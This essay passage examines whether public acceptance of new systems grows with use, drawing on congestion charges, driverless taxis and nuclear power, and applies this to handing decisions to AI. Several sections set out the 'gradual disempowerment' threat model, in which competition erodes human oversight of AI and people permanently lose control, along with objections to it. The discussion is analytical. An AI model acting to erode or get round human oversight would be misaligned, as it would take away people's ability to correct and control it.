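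Many people forgot that they had changed their minds. In 2006, 29% of voters both backed the charge and said they had become more positive about it that year. In a 2007 poll, only 13% of voters remembered becoming more positive in 2006. Drivers also failed to notice about three quarters of the reduction in their own car trips. Anyone who wants to know whether people have come to accept an AI system should therefore ask them before it is introduced, because they may not remember afterwards what they used to think.

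Experience raised support less in Gothenburg, which introduced a congestion charge in 2013. About 57% of voters opposed the charge in an advisory referendum in September 2014, but the city kept it. Gothenburg had less congestion before the charge, so drivers had less to gain. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that support nevertheless rose in both Stockholm and Gothenburg after the charges began, then slipped slightly after the authorities revised them.

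### Charges that voters never tried

Edinburgh held its referendum in February 2005, before any charge was in place, and about 74% voted against one. In December 2008 about 79% of voters in Greater Manchester rejected a charge that came with nearly £3 billion of transport investment. In *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*, T&E, a group that campaigns for cleaner transport, says Stockholm voted differently from Edinburgh because its voters had seen the benefits first. T&E also says opposition to London's charge largely disappeared once the charge proved effective.

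The order probably mattered, but holding a trial first might not have changed the results in Edinburgh and Manchester. If a trial had raised support in Edinburgh by 19 points, as it did in Stockholm, the yes vote would have risen from about 26% to 45%, and the charge would still have lost. A rise of 31 points, which Stockholm had reached by the end of 2007, would have brought Edinburgh to 57% and Manchester to 52%. Nobody knows whether opinion in either place would have moved that far.

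This is a *selection problem*, because only measures that are introduced can become popular through experience. Suppose 20 cities consider a charge that experience would make popular in 10 of them. If politicians can tell which 10 and introduce it only there, every study of a working charge will find that people came round to it. A forecaster who read those studies would expect the same in all 20 cities and be wrong about half of them. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* points out that few cities have dared to defy public opposition to such charges, and even fewer have succeeded.

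Part of this problem doesn't apply to Stockholm, because the Greens forced the trial through when the public was against it. But the city was a promising place for a trial. Journeys on its main roads took about three times as long as on empty roads, and public transport already carried 60% to 65% of motorised trips to and from the centre, so many drivers had an alternative.

Governments will face the same choice with AI. They will presumably start by automating decisions where the benefits are obvious and few people object, such as matching job seekers to vacancies. If people come to like that, it won't show that they would also have come to like automated parole decisions.

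### Learning, habit or resignation

People may come to accept a new rule because they learn that it works better than they expected, because they get used to it and stop noticing it, or because they see no point in objecting to something they can't change. Those who have learned that it works should keep supporting it as long as the results are good, but the support of those who are only resigned to it could collapse once they see a way out.

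Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, tested whether people persuade themselves to like a change once it takes effect. She measured attitudes immediately before and after three changes, which left little time for learning or habit. In San Francisco, people surveyed just after the city banned the sale of plastic water bottles viewed the ban more favorably than people surveyed just before.

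The second change was a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios in Ontario. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, 248 smokers first reported how much of their smoking they did in such places. In a second survey, those who answered before the ban gave about the same figures, while those who answered after it remembered smoking there less than they had originally reported, which would make the ban seem like a smaller loss.

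The third study followed 621 Americans through Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Their attitudes to his presidency improved in the three days afterwards, whether or not they reported learning anything new about him. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that attitudes improved even among people who had preferred another candidate or thought he performed badly at the inauguration. Laurin concludes that polls about a planned policy will overestimate the opposition it meets.

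She is probably right about the direction, but her studies measured attitudes only within days of each change. Trump's approval rating in Gallup's polls started at 45% and was below 40% by that summer. Any lift he got from taking office didn't keep his rating from falling as people reacted to what he did next.

*Expectations and changing attitudes of bar workers* compares the same workers' answers to questions of fact and fairness before and after Scotland's 2006 ban on smoking in pubs. This comparison offers a way to separate learning from self-persuasion.

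| Statement | Workers | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ban harms pubs' business | Smokers | 59% | 22% |
| The ban harms pubs' business | Non-smokers | 40% | 14% |
| The ban is unfair to smokers | Smokers | 44% | 36% |
| The ban is unfair to smokers | Non-smokers | 8% | 6% |

Bar workers could see for themselves whether the customers stayed away, and their views on that changed a great deal. Their views on fairness hardly changed, and the shift among smokers could be due to chance. If they had mainly been making peace with a rule they were stuck with, one would expect fairness to move at least as much, since nothing that happened in the pub could contradict them. (Most non-smokers already thought the ban was fair, so their answers had little room to improve.)

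People who live with an accurate AI system might become less afraid of mistakes but still believe that humans should decide because humans are the ones affected. That view was common in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey.

In Stockholm, resignation can't easily explain the referendum result, because the charge was off by then and voters could keep it off by voting no. Resignation may explain some of the later rise in support to 72%, since no party was proposing to abolish the charge by then. The early change in attitudes probably came mostly from people learning what the charge did. Eliasson reports that attitudes to the charge depended most on what effects people thought it had, although people who already liked it may also have been readier to notice shorter queues.

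### Driverless taxis

All of Stockholm's drivers had to live with the charge, whereas some people choose to ride in driverless taxis and everyone else only shares the road with them.

The American Automobile Association (AAA) has surveyed US drivers about self-driving cars since 2016, when three in four were afraid to ride in one, according to Automotive Fleet. The share who were afraid later fell to 63% and then rose to 73% within months, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018); an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona that March. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports another rise, from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023. By January 2025 the share was 61%, according to FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

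In the same 2025 survey, 53% of drivers said they would not choose to ride in a driverless taxi (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that comfort with driverless taxis declined over those years, while comfort with driverless trains grew.

Ridership grew rapidly in the meantime. Waymo, the largest operator, gave about 10,000 rides a week in the spring of 2023. In September 2026 it gave 1,528,823 in California alone, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By then it operated in 13 US metropolitan areas (Herger 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). The following month it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles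 of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

A company can set ridership records every month while most people remain afraid of its product, because passengers are still a small minority. Even if a different person had taken each of those California rides, under 1% of the state's residents would have ridden in a given week.

Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports on a survey of 8,567 US adults in early 2026. About 7% said they had ridden in a self-driving car. That would be nearly 19 million people, which seems high, so some may have counted shuttles or cars with driver assistance. Of those who said they had ridden in one, 72% would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of those who hadn't.

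People who are terrified of driverless cars don't book one, so some of the gap in comfort between riders and non-riders may have existed before the first ride. The survey asked everyone only once, so it can't show how much. Even if riding explained the whole gap, it would have raised comfort among US adults as a whole by 7% of 51 points, which is less than four points.

Batur and Pendyala measured attitudes to control as well as comfort. Three in four Americans want to be able to take manual control if something goes wrong, and the same share think communities should have a say in how transport uses AI. Riders were just as likely as non-riders to want both. Waymo passengers can't take the wheel, so riders evidently want the ride more than they want manual control, but riding hasn't stopped them from wanting that control. This is a useful check on the coding logs, where experienced users hand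 over more approvals to the software, because a log wouldn't record a wish to be able to take control.

People who live near driverless taxis but don't use them are less impressed by them. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026, more than a year after Waymo opened its service there to the public. According to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), 5% had used a driverless taxi in the past year. Only 9% considered them safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any form of transport in the survey. But 21% of women considered driverless services safe from harassment and crime, compared with 13% for services with drivers, such as Uber.

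So daily exposure to the cars hasn't shifted opinion the way it shifted in Stockholm. It is difficult to say whether it has made Angelenos any more accepting than people elsewhere. In Britain, where far fewer people have had the chance to ride in a driverless taxi, 73% are uneasy about driverless cars, according to YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*. But the results for the two places come from different questions, one about unease and the other about safety, and the places differ in many other ways. A better comparison would put the same questions to residents of two similar cities, before and after the service reached one of them.

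Telling people about the technology doesn't seem to build their confidence in it the way using it does. Pavlov's *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* describes a survey in which the share of Americans who could correctly define full automation rose from 43% to 58% in two years, while an index of their confidence in it stayed flat.

Some residents may also lose income because of a service they didn't ask for. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that Uber and Lyft drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived, though other things may have contributed. A driver who has lost income could be convinced that the cars are safe and still vote to ban them.

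### Accidents and lasting opposition

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding it.

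Regulators and the parent company ended Cruise's service after an accident, so passengers never got the chance to show whether they would have come back, though Cruise is often used as an example of an accident destroying public acceptance. The AAA survey published the following March found that 66% of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars, slightly fewer than the year before, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024). Waymo kept operating in the same city and grew. The accident and Cruise's handling of it brought down one company without visibly turning the country against the technology. An accident can therefore end an arrangement even if most people's opinion of it stays the same.

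Nuclear power is a clearer case of experience failing to bring acceptance, since decades of reliable electricity didn't build enough goodwill to survive one disaster. Italy had run nuclear plants since the 1960s when its voters turned against them in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union. In 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan, 94% of Italians who voted rejected a plan to build new plants. Japan had used nuclear power for more than four decades before Fukushima, but afterwards opponents of restarting its reactors outnumbered supporters in the *Asahi Shimbun* newspaper's polls until 2023.

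Opposition can fade again when the alternatives get worse. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, after a steep rise in energy prices, and 59% of respondents in a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month thought the closure was wrong. Austria is also known for opposing nuclear power but, like Edinburgh and Manchester, it voted before introduction. In 1978 its voters narrowly rejected a finished plant that had never produced any electricity, so Austrians never found out whether living with it would have changed their minds.

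### What separates the cases

| Case | Ease of reversal | Visible benefit | Serious accident | Who bears the risk or cost | Opinion after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm's charge | Easy | Much shorter queues | None | Mostly drivers, who also gained | Majority in favour |
| Gothenburg's charge | Easy | Small | None | Mostly drivers | Rose, but lost a referendum |
| Driverless taxis in the US | Easy for passengers | Clear to passengers | Yes | Passengers, other road users and taxi drivers | Riders comfortable, most others not |
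| Nuclear power in Italy and Japan | Slow and expensive | Hard to notice | Yes, at home or abroad | People near the plants and later generations | Long periods of opposition |

With so few cases and several features changing at once, nobody can work out how much each feature matters. Gothenburg is the most useful comparison because its charge was about as easy to reverse as Stockholm's and caused no accident. The obvious difference is that Gothenburg's drivers got less benefit for what they paid. Attitudes to driverless taxis also suggest that visible benefits matter, since riders are much more positive than people who only encounter the cars in traffic. But riders chose to use the taxis, so they may have been more positive to begin with.

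The four features alone don't determine whether the public accepts a technology. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, and its public has mostly supported it, though the risks are the same as elsewhere and the benefit is just as invisible. Reversibility may also matter more for getting permission than for changing minds. Texans support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies, according to Ardary (2026), in *Poll*. People who don't yet trust a system might agree to a trial they can end, as Stockholm's voters could, but refuse the same system if the decision is permanent.

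## Arguments for and against extending this evidence to a lasting arrangement

Nobody has yet lived for decades under a settled division of decisions between people and AI systems, so any forecast about such an arrangement has to extend evidence from other situations. Usage logs record choices that people can mostly undo the next day, and poll respondents lose nothing by their answers. There are decent arguments for relying on each source, and also an argument for relying on neither, because competition and institutions might settle the matter whatever individuals say or do.

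### The argument from conduct

Those who trust what people do over what they say usually argue that a choice shows how much people want a thing, and not just whether they like it, because choosing it means giving something else up. They add that people's conduct changes as they learn what a system can do, and that what people use this year is a good guide to what they will use next year. They conclude that people who keep handing decisions to AI will accept an arrangement in which AI makes most decisions.

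The claim about cost holds where someone gives up money or effort, as in the experiments on control premiums. It fails for much of the everyday record. Approving an agent's command takes one keystroke, and the harm from a bad approval may come months later or fall on somebody else. In a lasting arrangement, much of the harm would fall on people like the parole applicant, who don't appear in any log of choices.

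People's stated opinions change with experience, just as their conduct does, as Stockholm's polls on the congestion charge showed. A poll of people who have lived with a system therefore has the same advantage as evidence from their conduct.

The strongest part of the argument is the claim that people's current use of AI predicts their future use, which is probably true. The weak part is the last step, from use to support for a lasting arrangement. Someone who lets an agent book flights, sort email and pay bills has made three separate choices, each of which they can take back. They haven't chosen a society in which nobody can appeal to a human, and they might vote against one, as Californians voted against keeping hens in cages while buying eggs from caged hens.

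### The argument from words

A lasting arrangement binds everyone and is hard to reverse. Pollsters ask about such rules, for example whether AI should make the final decision on parole, while a log records what one person did with one task. If people act on their opinions when they make the collective choice, polls should predict the result better than logs.

But society may never make that choice at any one moment. If banks, employers and welfare offices each automate a little at a time, nobody will ask the public to make the decision described in the poll. Pollsters also rarely say how long the arrangement would last, what it would cost to keep humans in charge, or whether anyone could end it. The Collective Intelligence Project came closer than most to asking about a lasting arrangement when it asked whether AI should *never* set a criminal sentence.

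People do act on such opinions when they can vote on the issue separately, as they did in the egg and data centre ballots, but other issues easily outweigh these opinions when voters choose between candidates.

What people say can also show their motives, which logs don't record. Wheeler and colleagues cite Shao and colleagues' audit of 844 tasks in 104 US occupations, in which workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI agents. For nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary. Some were presumably worried about their jobs. That worry is weak evidence that the work needs a human, but it makes workers likely to resist handing the work over.

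### Control lost in small steps

Both arguments assume that what people want will largely determine what they get. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt this in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start from the claim that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

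If AI does the same work more cheaply, that dependence disappears. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and countries face similar pressure from rival countries. This is a collective trap like the tax advisers', but across a whole society. Each loss of human influence then contributes to others. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as in some oil states, and the companies can spend their profits on lobbying for more automation. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence that no person or AI system had planned. Logs could show a person agreeing to each step even if that person consistently told pollsters they opposed the final arrangement.

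A simple calculation shows how the steps add up. Suppose people reserve 1,000 kinds of decision for themselves and each year hand over a tenth of those that remain. They hand over 100 in the first year, 90 in the second and 81 in the third. The share they still hold after *t* years is

0.9^t

which is about 35% after ten years. More than half the decisions have gone by the end of the seventh year, although no single year's handover was larger than the first.

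The example assumes that the rate never changes, that people never take back a decision they have handed over, and that no new kinds of decision arise for people to keep. All three assumptions are doubtful. People will probably hand over easy cases such as job matching before hard ones such as parole, which would slow the process. Competition could speed it up. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which the share of tasks that AI can't do falls to zero in a fixed time, whereas in the example it never reaches zero.

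Delegation would stop short of covering every decision if people permanently protected a fifth of them, or if they took back 5% of the delegated decisions each year while still handing over a tenth of the rest.

| Share still with humans | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 35% | 12% | 4% |
| A fifth of decisions protected | 48% | 30% | 23% |
| 5% of delegated decisions taken back each year | 46% | 36% | 34% |

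The share can't fall below 20% with the protected list, and it settles at a third with the returns. But a list works only while people enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that require human oversight to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value is lost to a rule, the more companies gain by getting round it.

Counting decisions also treats them all as equally important. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes permanent disempowerment as losing both influence and any realistic means of regaining it, so dependence or temporary delegation is not enough. By that standard, the 35% means little unless we know which decisions it covers. People who kept only 5% of decisions could reclaim the rest if that 5% included elections, lawmaking and the power to switch systems off, while people who kept 35% could not if those decisions were all about restaurant menus and paint colours.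 A list of protected decisions therefore has to include the decision about what is on it.

### Objections to the gradual story

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, objects that the argument doesn't explain how *all* humans would lose power if AI systems did what their owners wanted. Wages might vanish, but AI's owners would receive the income from it. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and a strong incentive to keep control. The notes estimate that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power among a few people or a disaster caused by misaligned AI.

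That is a serious objection to the claim about humanity as a whole, but it is less useful for predicting what most people would accept. If a handful of owners held final authority, a human would still make the final decision, as poll respondents say they want, but nearly all of those respondents would have lost their say in it.

Another argument in the notes is that a slow problem leaves time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this argument and answer that the problem may, as it develops, damage the means of responding, such as elections and protest.

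Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) questions whether humans were ever in control. It argues that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but that societies rarely unite that way, and it sees no reason why AI systems in China and America would. It expects "checks and balances forever". This point about collusion only partly answers Kulveit and colleagues, who blame competition, because rivals can compete their way into a bad outcome without cooperating. The post's argument that cheap AI could leave ownership widely spread is stronger, because people who own the systems keep an income and some influence.

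Jedlička (2026) raises a more sociological objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would counteract it. People notice what is happening to them and organise, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička also expects the EU, China and the United States to take different paths, which makes a single worldwide decline in human control less likely.

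If this is right, polls are more valuable, because organisers have to work with the objections people state. The history is less encouraging about how much resistance achieves. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and the data centre votes have so far restricted the buildings but not what the computers inside are allowed to decide.

### Autonomy as a design decision

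*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI can become more capable without becoming more independent. It describes five versions of a research agent with the same abilities, in which the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can only read the activity logs and pull an emergency switch. The essay also proposes that an outside body issue certificates that limit how independently a particular agent may act.

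This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that capability alone forces people to give up control, but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument depends on incentives. A developer can build an agent that consults its user, but may lose customers to a developer whose agent doesn't. Certificates would change that only if the law or large buyers required them. The essay also leaves the choice with developers rather than users or poll respondents, as when Anthropic changed Claude Code's default. So it gives reason to think that human control can survive, and that institutions will decide how much of it does.

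The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* concedes that requiring a human to approve every action usually leads to rubber-stamping, or to losing out to a less safe competitor. It says audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and regulation are more promising, and that regulators have ended races to the bottom on safety in industries such as meatpacking, mining and aviation. It also argues that carelessness hurts companies in the market, citing Waymo, which has outlasted less cautious rivals.

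The essay acknowledges that social media went differently, partly because its harms are hard to trace to a particular product. Automated decisions about people may be more like social media than taxis, because an applicant whom software wrongly turns down may never learn of the mistake, whereas everyone can see a crash.

### Being able to leave

A programmer who dislikes auto mode can switch it off in a second, but leaving a lasting arrangement would be slow and expensive. For that reason alone, a sensible person could accept auto mode and still reject a lasting arrangement.

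Suppose a woman thinks an automated welfare office has a 70% chance of working well, which would be worth $1,000 a year to her, and a 30% chance of working badly, which would cost her $4,000 a year. She will know which after one year. If the government can scrap a bad system at that point, her average gain over 20 years is

0.7 × 20 × $1,000 − 0.3 × 1 × $4,000 = $12,800

If nobody can scrap it, she bears the loss for all 20 years:

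0.7 × 20 × $1,000 − 0.3 × 20 × $4,000 = −$10,000

She should accept the first offer and refuse the second, even though her beliefs and tastes are the same in both cases. Nearly all of today's conduct involves arrangements people can leave, so it is a good deal weaker as evidence about a permanent one. The difference weakens the evidence from poll refusals less, since permanence gives people who already object another reason to do so. Respondents who accept supervised AI might be less willing if they thought they could never withdraw.

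Once an arrangement is established, people's continued use of it becomes almost worthless as evidence of what they think of it. Jedlička gives the example of railway track widths. Parliament settled the width in Britain with a law of 1846, and the Union's victory in the Civil War helped settle it in the United States, where more than twenty widths had been in use. People who take a train today are not expressing a view about the width of the track.

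### Losing the skill to decide

People can withdraw from an arrangement only if somebody can still do the work. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, let some participants use an AI assistant on 12 fraction problems, then removed it without warning. On three further problems, these participants got 57% right, compared with 74% for those who never had the assistant.

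The measured gap was probably too large, because weak participants could pass the screening by copying the AI's answers. In a second experiment, which screened everyone beforehand, the scores were 71% and 77%. Participants who said they had mostly asked for answers scored 65%, and those who had asked for hints scored 76%, though they chose how to use the assistant. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people used more help on logic puzzles when it was made cheaper, and those who asked for help did worse once it was no longer available.

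These sessions were short, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such results don't establish a lasting loss of skill. The best-known evidence from working professionals concerns colonoscopy, in which AI can point out growths on a video screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. But critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) pointed out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. Two related measures also didn't clearly fall.

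*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the trial can't rule out a fall of about five percentage points. The AI also hadn't improved the experienced doctors' results while they used it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

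Skills could still disappear even if nobody who has them forgets them. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for work they think AI will take over, so the next generation would never learn it. Later evidence from what people do would then be weaker, because a log looks the same whether someone prefers AI or no longer has an alternative. Evidence from what people say would also be weaker, because those who say a human should decide presumably mean a competent human.

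### When the reviewer is worse than the AI

Human review improves decisions only while the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of an AI system's mistakes and wrongly overturns 5% of its correct decisions. If the system is right 80% of the time, review fixes 8 decisions in 100 and spoils 4, which raises accuracy to 84%. If the system is right 98% of the time, the same reviewer fixes fewer than 1 and spoils about 5, which lowers accuracy to about 94%. At these rates, review lowers accuracy once the system is right more than about 89% of the time.

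Experiments show a similar pattern. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis of 74 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which humans and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but did better when the human was the stronger partner. In one bird-identification task that MIT Sloan describes, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Malone, one of the researchers, suggests that people who are better at a task are better at knowing when to trust the AI.

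Cachon, a researcher quoted in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, says that motivating an employee to inspect AI output can cost more as the AI improves. An inspector who almost never finds an error has little reason to keep looking.

*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will far outperform people in relatively few real-world tasks. It acknowledges that in chess, where AI already does, a human working with an AI can hardly do better than defer to it.

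AI that outperformed people would weaken the evidence from both logs and polls, though not equally. Many programmers still check an agent's work because they find mistakes in it, so their logs probably understate how much they would delegate to an agent that made almost none. Some poll respondents want a human involved for the same reason, and they might change their minds. Respondents who want humans to decide because humans are affected would not have that reason to change theirs. People can also keep final authority without reviewing individual cases. For example, a legislature that can't improve on an AI system's tax assessments can still set the tax rates.

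### Preferences that the arrangement produces

In an old fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used it in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain *adaptive preferences*, which are wants that people unknowingly adjust to fit what they can get. If people who never had a human judge say they don't want one, they may have learned that the AI judge is better, or they may have unknowingly adjusted to not having a human one.

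One way to test whether people who prefer the AI have learned something or only adjusted to not having a human is to offer them a human. Those who have learned something should still prefer the AI, while those who had only adjusted may change their minds. The Stockholm referendum was a little like this test, because the congestion charge was off when people voted to bring it back.

The effect could be much larger with AI than with a road charge. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it, and that many past societies would have found the modern attachment to individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly sceptical, but the version of gradual disempowerment it finds most convincing is one in which people who gain from handing things to AI adopt beliefs that justify doing so and pick AI systems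 that play down what they are losing. Preferences can also move the other way. Jedlička cites *reactance*, the tendency to resist threats to one's freedom, which could make human judgment more attractive as it became scarce.

Adaptive preferences, which people form to fit the circumstances they live in, make both what people say and what they do weaker evidence about later generations. Today's respondents and users all grew up in a world where people made nearly all the decisions. Their grandchildren might use an AI court without hesitation and tell pollsters that they approve of it. The poll results would then match the usage logs, but partly because the arrangement had shaped both. The grandchildren's approval would be little evidence of whether people today would have chosen the arrangement.

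A society could get better evidence by keeping humans in charge of some courts and welfare offices and letting people choose between these and the automated ones. This would also keep some people in practice at making the decisions.
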